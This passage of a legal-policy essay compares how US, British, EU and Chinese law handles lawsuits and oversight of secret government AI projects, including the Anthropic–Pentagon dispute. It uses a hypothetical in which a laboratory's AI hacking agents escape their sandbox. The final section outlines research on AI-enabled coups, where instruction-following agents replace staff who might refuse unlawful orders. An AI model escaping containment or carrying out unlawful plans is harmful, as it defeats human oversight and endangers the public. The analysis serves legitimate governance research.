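The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its statement on Lin's decision, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. It also says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. The first point is a strong reason to write careful contracts and keep a second supplier. The second is weaker, because Anthropic was refusing to sell a product for certain uses, and the Pentagon remained free to buy another.

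Technology companies worry about the precedent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that the September ruling is troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity had filed briefs for Anthropic.

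On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final order in August would normally make the appeal moot. An appeal of the final order would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagreed about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

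While both rulings stand, the outcome is a compromise that neither side asked for. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for its own accounts or for other customers. But the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

### What the government did not argue

Lin's order does not record the government claiming the state secrets privilege or arguing that the dispute was a political question. The government raised narrower objections, such as that some agencies had made no final decision and that a court could not issue a declaration against the President. The APA's waiver of sovereign immunity applied because Anthropic sought court orders rather than damages.

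The government may have had little choice but to forgo the state secrets privilege. Its case rested on a contract negotiation that both sides had described to the press, and on a memorandum with hardly any technical detail. Claiming that the evidence was secret would have sounded odd after two posts on social media. In a future dispute, officials could easily base an exclusion on an intelligence report, limit disclosure under section 3252 and then argue that no court may review the decision.

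Anthropic was also an unusually strong plaintiff. It could easily show an injury, because it estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its opponents had published their motives. Its own executives could explain what the company could do to a deployed model, so it did not need the Pentagon's files to disprove the main accusation. It had the money to fight in two courts at once, but it still lost one of the cases.

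The excluded vendor in the imagined federal project would have few of these advantages. Suppose it is a small company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and the project's managers stop using the software because a classified report links one of the company's investors to a foreign intelligence service. The company has given no interviews, and nobody has insulted it online.

If the agency uses section 4713, the company gets a notice and can petition the D.C. Circuit. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms near a Navy training area in Oregon, that court held that an owner must see the unclassified evidence before the government takes its property. It did not require the government to disclose the classified evidence. The judges could read the intelligence report in private, but the monitoring company, which would not have seen it, could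 not tell them that the report had confused its investor with someone of the same name.

The managers may not need either statute. Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and that it could enforce even an unlawful boycott by quietly declining to give contracts to companies that ignored it. A supplier that lost contracts this way would have no order to challenge and no post to use as evidence in court.

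## How Britain, the European Union and China handle the same problem

If the laboratory whose agents hacked the company belonged to Britain, an EU country or China, the company would still face legal barriers. They would arise in different places, and some of the American ones would not exist.

### Suing the British government

Before 1947 nobody could sue the British government for a tort, and people with other claims needed the monarch's permission. Part I of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 ended both rules, a year after Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA). The British act makes the Crown, the legal name for the central government, liable for the torts of its "servants or agents" as if it were "a private person of full age and capacity".

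The 1947 Act has no general exception for policy choices, foreign injuries or deliberate wrongs. Judges consider policy when they decide whether officials owed the claimant a duty of care. The hacked company's best precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970). In 1962 seven young offenders escaped from a work party on Brownsea Island while the three officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government could be liable for the officers' carelessness. Staff who ignored alerts from a sandbox did something similar. But the company's case may be harder, because the duty in *Dorset Yacht* covered boats near the island and an AI agent can reach almost any computer in the world.

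English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial loss, so a company that had only paid for an investigation would struggle to recover that money from any defendant, public or private.

A claim against the Crown would also need a negligent human, because the Crown is liable for the acts of a servant or agent only if the claimant could have sued that person. The 1947 Act also makes the Crown liable for breaching the duties that come with controlling property. In theory, this could include the English rule of strict liability for dangerous things that escape from land. But the House of Lords narrowed that rule in 2003, and it probably does not cover software that escapes over a network.

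Unlike American officials, ministers can certify that an act was necessary for defence or for training the forces when a case depends on whether the Crown properly used its prerogative powers. The court must accept the certificate. A minister could plausibly certify that the tests were necessary, but could hardly say the same about ignoring the alerts.

Part II of the 1947 Act forbids injunctions against the Crown in civil proceedings and lets judges declare the parties' rights instead. LCCSA's *Davidson v Scottish Ministers 2005* explains that the House of Lords limited this bar to private-law claims. The company could therefore use judicial review, the British counterpart of a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, to seek an order stopping the tests.

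### Combat immunity

The 1947 Act originally barred most injury claims by service members, much as *Feres* does in the United States. The Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987 lifted the bar but lets a minister revive it in a national emergency or for warlike operations abroad. Soldiers hurt in Iraq could therefore sue, except where combat immunity applied. Under that judge-made rule, nobody owes a duty of care while fighting the enemy.

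In 2003 one British Challenger tank fired on another near Basra, killing a corporal and injuring two other soldiers. The claimants in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) blamed the ministry, rather than the crew that fired, for failing to provide better training and devices that automatically tell friend from foe. The UK Supreme Court let the claims go to trial, holding that combat immunity covers active operations but not earlier decisions about training and equipment, when "there is time to think things through". Three of the seven justices disagreed, and according to Solomou's *Case Comment* (2013), two of them thought the claims were unsuitable for a court.

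If an AI targeting system mistook a British soldier on its own side for an enemy, he could use *Smith* to challenge the decision to buy or deploy the system. The majority warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on commanders, so he might still lose at trial.

Foreign civilians have a weaker claim. In *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), a judge held the ministry liable to Kosovan men whom British peacekeepers had shot at. But in *Rahmatullah v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the Supreme Court held that foreigners cannot bring tort claims over certain governmental acts that Britain authorizes in military operations abroad. An authorized airstrike would probably be such an act, so the relatives of people killed in an AI-assisted strike might do little better in British courts than in American ones.

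### Closed hearings, step by step

Britain differs most from the United States in how its courts handle secret evidence. Their older method, still in use, is public interest immunity, which, like the *Reynolds* privilege, prevents either side from using the evidence. In 2026 a judge granted the Ministry of Defence's application in a damages claim by a former employee of a defence contractor, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Emma Louise Fenelon and Gareth Rhys appear for the Ministry of Defence* (2026).

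American courts may dismiss a case when secrecy deprives the government of a valid defence. In Britain, by contrast, ministers complained that they had to pay to settle claims they could not answer without revealing secrets. The government settled such claims from former Guantánamo detainees who accused Britain of complicity in their mistreatment. It still asked the Supreme Court to rule that judges could hear secret evidence with the claimants excluded. In *Al Rawi v The Security Service* (2011), the court refused because only Parliament could authorise such a departure from a normal trial.

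Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013. If the hacked company sued a British laboratory in the High Court, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The minister, the company or the judge proposes a closed procedure. A minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity.
2. The judge may allow it if somebody would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if a closed procedure serves "the fair and effective administration of justice".
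3. The Attorney General may appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the company's interests but does not take instructions from it. The advocate can talk to the company freely until the secret material arrives.
4. The government asks to withhold particular material, and the advocate can argue for disclosure. The judge must let the government withhold anything whose release would damage national security, however badly the company needs it, but must consider ordering a summary.
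5. If the government refuses to hand over something the judge has ordered it to disclose or summarize, the judge can stop it from relying on the point or make it concede the point.
6. Once disclosure is complete, the judge reviews the procedure and must end it if it no longer serves justice.
7. The trial has open and closed parts. The advocate questions witnesses in the closed part, and the judge can keep secret reasons in a separate judgment that the company never reads.

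The judge could therefore use the laboratory's logs to decide the case without making them public. The advocate could ask a technician why four alerts went unanswered, and the judge could find negligence and award damages. An American court might instead dismiss the case because of the same logs.

### Does the British procedure work?

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of the closed material procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that without it, almost all of the cases could not have gone ahead, or would have been settled because the government could not present its defence. The procedure also helped some claimants. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. Ouseley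 thought it would have lost without the closed evidence.

His list of cases, however, included no damages claim that the government had fought to trial, although ministers had promoted the law largely as a way to fight such claims. Many of the claims settled on confidential terms. Ouseley reasonably answered that both sides could settle on a sounder basis when they knew what the judge would see.

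Closed cases can also take many years. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists claims for wrongful arrest in Northern Ireland in which the police asked for a closed procedure in January 2016 and the court dismissed the claims in spring 2025. In the year to June 2025, ministers made 12 applications for closed procedures and others made one. Judges approved 16 applications, including some from earlier years, and revoked none.

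The basic objection to secret evidence is that people cannot answer what they never see. JUSTICE's *Al Rawi (or Deghayes) and others v The Security Service and others* quotes Lord Kerr's statement in that case that the right to know the case against you is an "elementary and essential prerequisite of fairness". A special advocate only partly meets this objection. Under the Ministry of Justice's court rules, an advocate who has seen the secret material needs permission from the court or the government to discuss the case with the client. The client can write to the advocate, who may normally send back only an acknowledgement.

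This would be a serious handicap in an AI case. Suppose the laboratory's secret logs appear to show that the agents left the company's network after an hour. The company's engineers might know that its clocks were wrong that day, but the advocate could not ask them without permission. The company also could not tell whether the advocate had missed the clock error.

Some of the advocates have also lost confidence in the system. In April 2024, 25 of them, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments because the government had not supported them properly, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Their pay scale had not changed since 2001. The following month, the government responded to Ouseley's recommendations, arguing that closed hearings balance open justice against national security (UK government, *The Government response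 to the independent report*).

A closed hearing is surely better for the hacked company than dismissal, but worse than an open trial with a few documents blacked out. A government that can get a closed hearing has less reason to accept that kind of trial. Congress could adopt the procedure most easily for FTCA claims, which judges already decide without a jury.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates public bodies as well as companies, but it does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption applies whether a ministry or a contractor runs the system. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the law's drafters had limited room to regulate these systems.

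Because of the word "exclusively", if a defence ministry lends its model to the police or a benefits office, the Act can apply to that use. The Act would not cover a laboratory that only tests hacking agents for the army.

The hacked company would then have to rely on national law, which can be generous. After a French army munitions store blew up at Saint-Denis in 1916, France's highest administrative court made the state compensate a neighbour without proof of fault, because the store had exposed people nearby to an abnormal risk (*Regnault-Desroziers*, 1919). The US Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected strict liability for dangerous government activities in *Laird v. Nelms*. To compensate the hacked company, a French court would have to accept that a company on the same internet counts as a neighbour. It would also have to treat the tests as peacetime work, since French law normally gives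 no compensation for military operations without a statute.

### National security as an excuse in Europe

European judges do not let a government escape review merely by citing national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), digital rights groups challenged French rules that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's communications. France argued that national security put the rules beyond EU law. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because the rules imposed duties on private companies. It allowed blanket retention only for a limited period, in response to a serious threat that was real and either present or foreseeable, and subject to review by a court or independent body.

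The ruling also covers software that automatically analyses everybody's traffic and location data. A state may use it only when facing a similar threat and subject to independent review, and a person must check each positive result before officials act against anyone. These conditions would significantly limit a surveillance model, but a state can avoid EU law by collecting the data itself, without ordering a company to help.

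The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain, would still have jurisdiction. Its approach to standing is almost the reverse of *Clapper*. Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, won *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) although he could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone. The court let him challenge the surveillance law itself because it could affect anyone with a mobile phone and Russia offered no effective way to complain.

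Amnesty International got further challenging British surveillance than American surveillance. Its American branch lost in *Clapper* for lack of standing. In 2015 a British tribunal that examines intelligence files in secret told Amnesty that GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, had kept some of the group's communications for too long. Amnesty and other groups had already gone to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted bulk interception in principle but found that Britain's system lacked essential safeguards, including independent approval of warrants.

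The European Court of Human Rights is more lenient about secret evidence. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) describes the court's rulings, culminating in *Kennedy v. United Kingdom*, that national security may justify withholding such evidence from a claimant. A citizen who suspects surveillance could therefore bring a case there without proof of interception, but might never learn what the files contained.

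### China

People can sue the government in China, and courts there hear more than 200,000 new administrative cases a year. But the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from accepting suits over "acts of state" in areas such as national defence and foreign affairs. The Supreme People's Court has defined these as acts done in the name of the state by bodies such as the State Council, the Central Military Commission and the defence and foreign ministries.

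This resembles the American political question doctrine, except that an American judge decides whether a question is political and publishes reasons that a higher court can review, while a Chinese court can refuse to register the case. Chinese law requires the court to refuse in writing and allows an appeal, but judges answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to test how far the military's powers extend.

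The State Compensation Law would not help much either. It covers wrongs by administrative bodies and by the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, but has no provision for the armed forces. If a civilian ministry ran the laboratory, the company would have to ask that ministry for payment before it could sue. For most property damage, the company would recover only direct losses.

On paper, one Chinese rule favors plaintiffs more than American law does. If an agency does not produce evidence to justify its decision, the court normally treats the decision as unsupported by evidence. If the agency's conduct prevents a plaintiff from proving a loss, the agency has the burden of proof on the loss.

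Secrecy probably removes most of that advantage. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and economic development. Courts cannot present secret evidence in open session, and the parties cannot read it in the case file. Independent investigators also risk prison. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years for obtaining a database about Chinese oil wells.

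Outsiders know little about how often Chinese courts use the defence exclusion, because China has published far fewer judgments since 2021 and rejected cases may leave no public record. No published ruling appears to concern a military AI project. The company's best chance would be to sue a private contractor in an ordinary civil court, as in the United States, although a contractor with military backing might be no easier to beat.

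### Suing a foreign government in an American court

An American company hacked by a Chinese or Russian state laboratory would prefer to sue at home. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976 makes foreign states immune from suit in US courts unless a listed exception applies. Two exceptions could be relevant to hacking.

The tort exception covers injury, death or loss of property in the United States. Congress wrote it with accidents such as embassy car crashes in mind, and it excludes claims based on discretionary functions. A foreign laboratory could therefore defend its tests as policy choices, just as an American one could.

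The commercial activity exception covers conduct of the kind that private businesses engage in, even if the government had a public purpose. Courts have mostly refused to put state hacking in this category:

| Case | Alleged hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Ethiopia* (D.C. Circuit, 2017) | Ethiopia put spyware on an American's computer in Maryland | Immune, because part of the tort happened abroad |
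| *DNC v. Russia* (federal court in New York, 2019) | Russia stole the Democratic Party's emails | Immune, because the hack was not commerce and part of it happened abroad |
| *Broidy v. Qatar* (Ninth Circuit, 2020) | Qatar stole and leaked a Republican fundraiser's emails | Immune, because the hack was a policy choice and not commerce |
| *Azima v. RAK Investment Authority* (federal court in Washington, 2018) | An emirate's investment fund hacked a business associate | Not immune, because the hack was tied to a business dispute. An appeals court later ended the case because a contract required the parties to litigate in England |

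*Doe* would defeat most claims over an AI escape, because the D.C. Circuit held that the whole tort, including the planning, must occur in the United States. If staff in Shanghai carelessly built a sandbox and AI agents escaped from it and wrecked servers in Ohio, the negligence would have happened in China. The servers' owner might succeed if the foreign government had run the project from an office in America.

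The commercial exception allows lawsuits over ordinary business, so a state laboratory that sold access to its model and then lost an American customer's files could probably be sued over that contract. *Azima* suggests that hacking to gain an advantage in a deal might also fall under the exception, but the appeals court did not rule on that point.

Private contractors have no immunity under the FSIA. NSO Group, an Israeli company, argued that it was immune because it sold its spyware to governments. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2021 in a suit by the messaging service WhatsApp. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $4 million.

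Members of Congress proposed an exception for cyberattacks in 2019 and 2021, but neither bill passed. The obvious objection is that other countries could respond by allowing suits against the United States, which does a great deal of hacking itself.

### Suing the United States abroad

British courts can now hear some of these claims. Two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, say that Bahrain infected their computers with spyware and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held 3–2 that Bahrain was not immune, even if its agents had never entered Britain. British law requires "an act or omission in the United Kingdom", and the majority held that hacking a computer there is such an act. It compared the hack to an explosion caused by a drone controlled from abroad.

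Lord Leggatt dissented, arguing that people act where they are, not where the effects are felt. He found no other country that denied immunity when the foreign agent stayed outside its territory. His reasoning is close to the D.C. Circuit's in *Doe*, and it is the more natural account of where a person acts when typing a command. It works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own targets, because the agent could target London without anyone in Bahrain or Maryland typing a command aimed there. The majority's definition expressly includes acts by "automated or remote means".

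A person in London injured by an American laboratory's agents might be able to sue the United States there. A company the agents had hacked might not, because the British exception covers only death, personal injury and damage to tangible property, which might include a wrecked machine but would not include copied files. China's foreign immunity law, in force since January 2024, has a similar exception for injury and property damage caused by a foreign state's conduct on Chinese territory.

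## Checks that do not depend on a civil suit

If every civil suit against the imagined project failed, its managers would still need money from Congress, electricity and willing staff, and they could still go to prison for breaking the criminal law. Whether any of these checks restrains the managers depends on whether people with the power to object would learn of the project, whether those people could compel anything, and whether the executive could stop them.

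| Check | How it would learn of the project | What it can compel | How the executive can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Budget requests, secret briefings, complaints | It can refuse money and demand records | Brief very few members and resist subpoenas |
| Inspectors general | Audits and complaints | Documents, but no change to the tests | Dismiss them or block an inquiry |
| Privacy board | Access to counterterrorism records | Nothing, because it only advises | Dismiss members until it lacks a quorum |
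| Surveillance court | The government's own applications | Limits on surveillance | Leave facts out of an application |
| Criminal courts | A prosecution | Prison, or dismissal if secrets stay hidden | Decline to prosecute, or pardon |
| States | Land, water and power records | Conditions on private suppliers | Use federal land and federal immunity |
| The project's staff | They work there | Nothing, but they can refuse | Replace them with AI agents |

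### How few members of Congress may know

The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so Congress must approve a secret project's budget, but its members need not know what they are voting for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that congressional leaders hid the money in larger bills and told colleagues not to question it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about how $800 million passed in secret, estimates that only seven or eight members knew. Senator Harry Truman began asking about the unexplained costs, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop.

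Even the members of Congress who controlled the money got little detail. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in an internal memorandum that the funds came from the Army Corps of Engineers and from a budget for "Expediting Production". Officials had mentioned the project only "in a general way" to a House subcommittee, in closed sessions. Patterson added that members had heard a good deal from their constituents. The project also leaked constantly, leading to more than 1,500 investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). An AI project would need far fewer people than the 75,000 who worked at the Oak Ridge plant alone, so fewer constituents would have anything to tell their members.

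Congress has since created regular channels for learning about secret programmes. Intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. Before the United States carries out an operation abroad in which it intends to hide its role (a covert action), the President must approve it in writing and normally tell both committees. In extraordinary circumstances the President can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. The Pentagon reports its most secret programmes to the defence committees each year, but the defence secretary can limit the briefing to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

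A Pentagon laboratory that tests AI hacking agents would probably not have to notify Congress under the covert action law, which excludes traditional military activities. The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but that rule covers only effects the military intended. If an agent accidentally escaped into an American company's servers, neither law might apply.

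Members of Congress who are briefed may be unable to act on what they learn. After learning about a secret NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote his objections to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, explaining that he could not consult staff or lawyers, and kept a sealed copy. A senator working alone would find it even harder to judge whether an AI sandbox was safe than to assess a surveillance programme.

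### Money and subpoenas

Congress's greatest power is to refuse money. A new appropriation needs a majority in both houses, and the President cannot veto their refusal to pass one. But he can look for money elsewhere. In 2019, when Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, he moved billions of dollars from military budgets to pay for it.

Subpoenas work less well. A house of Congress can vote to hold an official in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information on the President's orders. Either house can send its own officers to arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s. It can also sue, as the House did after it subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after a settlement and a change of President.

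If Congress subpoenaed an AI contractor's logs, the executive branch could sue to stop the contractor from handing them over, even if it were willing. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded records from AT&T about warrantless wiretaps. The company was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit twice declined to rule outright for either side and pushed Congress and the executive to negotiate.

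The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, so they can disclose classified information there without the executive being able to block them. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But revealing how an AI hacking agent works could do real damage, so few members would want to do it.

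Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Passing a new statute over the President's veto would take two-thirds of each house. The new majority could more realistically add a condition to the annual defence budget, such as requiring a report on every escape, because vetoing that bill would also mean rejecting the President's own military funding.

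### Watchdogs the President can dismiss

Inspectors general investigate their agencies from within and report to both the agency head and Congress. They can demand almost any record their agency holds, so they are more likely than most members of Congress to discover a secret project, but they cannot order anyone to change a test. The defence secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence or operational plans, but must explain the decision to Congress.

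On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and a specific reason for each dismissal. Eight of them sued (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". If she reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them a month later.

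The plaintiffs may still win back pay, and in July 2026 Reyes set a schedule for both sides to seek a final ruling. But back pay would not restart an investigation that ended when the inspector general lost access to the building.

Congress now has less power to protect such officials from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without a reason, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. It left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and judges on the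 Court of Federal Claims, which would decide what the government owes a developer for its models.

The notice rule for inspectors general delays a dismissal but does not limit the President's reasons for it, so *Slaughter* does not clearly invalidate the rule. No court appears to have settled that question.

A President can disable a watchdog without abolishing it, as happened with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes, so it might examine a model that reads intercepted messages but not one that tests cyberattacks. In early 2025 Trump removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten from the five-seat board. The chair was already leaving, so only one member remained. The Record reported that the board could then not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

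A judge ruled the removals of LeBlanc and Felten unlawful in May 2025. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July and later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025). LeBlanc and Felten have a harder case than the trade commissioners had, because the statute that created their board does not expressly say the President needs a reason to remove members.

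Congress could design a board so that a President gains nothing by removing its members. The Congressional Research Service notes that lawmakers can still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. If a dangerous AI test needed the board's approval, dismissing the members would leave it without a quorum and stop the test. The same rule would let a hostile Senate halt the project by refusing to confirm new members, which is a serious drawback if an adversary is running similar tests.

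The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is harder to disable. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from federal judges with life tenure, and the government needs their approval for much of its surveillance inside the United States. But the judges depend heavily on what officials tell them. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He found part of the programme unconstitutional, and the agency changed it. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about its collection. The court could restrict what an AI model does with messages collected under its orders, but it has no role in AI tests that involve no surveillance.

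### An employee reports a danger

Suppose an engineer at an intelligence agency's AI laboratory sees that staff are ignoring alerts from the sandbox. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives the engineer a route to Congress:

1. The engineer sends a complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. A credible complaint goes to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
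4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the engineer can approach the committees directly, but must first notify the director and follow instructions for doing so securely.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law or a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity. A difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. A complaint about ignored alerts probably meets the definition, but a warning that the laboratory should not build such agents at all probably doesn't, even though the danger it describes might be greater.

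The procedure nearly failed in 2019, when an intelligence official complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to the committees, relying on Justice Department advice that the law did not cover it. The committees received the complaint after Atkinson told them it existed and members demanded it. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

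The complaint goes no further than the committees, which may investigate, hold a secret hearing or do nothing. The engineer cannot ask a judge to review how officials handled it. The law forbids retaliation, but the engineer must appeal within the executive branch, where a panel of inspectors general can recommend a remedy and the agency's head decides. An engineer who has lost a clearance also has little recourse in court.

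### Secrets in a criminal trial

In a criminal case, the government cannot use secret evidence against the defendant, and it cannot expect a conviction if it withholds evidence the defence needs. Before 1980, defendants who knew secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial, a tactic lawyers call graymail. The Classified Information Procedures Act, passed that year, lets a judge decide before trial how classified information may be used.

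The defendant must first list the classified information they expect to use. The judge holds a closed hearing and decides which items are relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can then offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of a fact, and the judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If no substitute meets that standard, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, but can instead drop only some counts or decide a point against the government.

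In a criminal prosecution, withholding secret evidence hurts the government's case, whereas in a civil suit the state secrets privilege often hurts the plaintiff's. If an engineer were charged with leaking an AI project's accident report, prosecutors might have to choose between revealing how the sandbox failed and dropping the case.

The same rule can protect officials who broke the law. Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and aided Nicaraguan rebels. An independent counsel brought the case, but only the Attorney General could release the classified evidence. He refused, and the judge dismissed the charges in 1989. A similar refusal could protect a manager charged over an illegal AI operation.

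Most such prosecutions would never begin, because a private citizen cannot force the Justice Department to prosecute anyone and the law that created independent counsels expired in 1999. Even a prosecution that goes forward can end in a pardon. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in the Iran-Contra affair, including former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was less than two weeks away.

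A county prosecutor in California could charge the laboratory's staff under the state's computer crime law, and a President could not pardon them because the pardon power does not cover state crimes. The defendants could move the case to federal court and rely on *In re Neagle* (1890), which held that California could not prosecute a deputy US marshal for shooting a man who had attacked a Supreme Court justice. Federal officers are immune if federal law authorized what they did and they did no more than was necessary and proper. A technician who followed a lawful test plan would probably qualify, but one who used the agents to read an ex-partner's email would not.

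### Land, water and power

States generally cannot regulate a federal AI laboratory directly, but they have more influence over its supplies. A large data centre needs a site, cooling and huge amounts of electricity, and states normally regulate local utilities, decide where power plants go and allocate water.

Federal law supports some of this state control. Agencies generally may not use appropriated money to buy electricity in ways that conflict with state utility law, although the Pentagon has exceptions. In *California v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal dam had to follow state conditions on water unless those conditions conflicted with Congress's orders. The Constitution also prevents the federal government from compelling state officials to carry out a federal programme, so a state can refuse to lend its staff or land.

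Outsiders can use a project's supplies to learn about it as well as to constrain it. In 2014 Utah's records committee ordered the city of Bluffdale to release figures it had kept secret on how much water an NSA data centre used. The figures did not show what the computers did. A state legislator's bill to cut off the centre's water did not pass.

That bill would have been legally vulnerable. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at a federal nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors. A limit that applied to every large data centre would therefore be legally safer, but it might drive away commercial developers that the state wants to attract.

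The federal government can avoid much of this by building on its own land, and it can also take private land if it pays for it. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. One is Oak Ridge, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, supplies the power. A state's control of electricity matters most when a project rents space from a private company and least when the federal government owns everything.

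### Staff who refuse, and agents that may not

Any large unlawful project needs people to carry it out. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of the secret NSA programme that had troubled Rockefeller, and President George W. Bush changed it, though no court had ordered him to.

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove this check. One is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, who examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. The other is by O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, who want developers to build agents that obey the law. Combined with the law on immunity, their argument runs as follows:

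1. Leaders depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the government.
2. Some of those people will refuse an unlawful order, partly because courts can punish them even when the leader is immune.
3. AI agents could do much of their work. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind agents that perform computer tasks as well as human experts.
4. An agent that simply follows instructions has no career or freedom to lose, and the law places its duties on people rather than software.
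5. A leader with immunity could therefore carry out an unlawful plan without needing anyone who might refuse or whom a court could punish.

Immunity matters because aides have weaker legal protection than the President, and this restrains him only while aides still do the work.

The historical evidence for that premise is mixed. The NSA programme had run for more than two years before anyone threatened to resign, and many employees had cooperated with it. Soldiers must presume that most orders are lawful. But a leader cannot know in advance which employee will object, and that uncertainty may deter some plans.

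The third premise is strongest for hacking and surveillance, which people already do at computers. It is weaker for arresting opponents or holding a building, which would still take soldiers or very capable robots. So a secret AI project could lose its internal critics long before a President could govern without an army.

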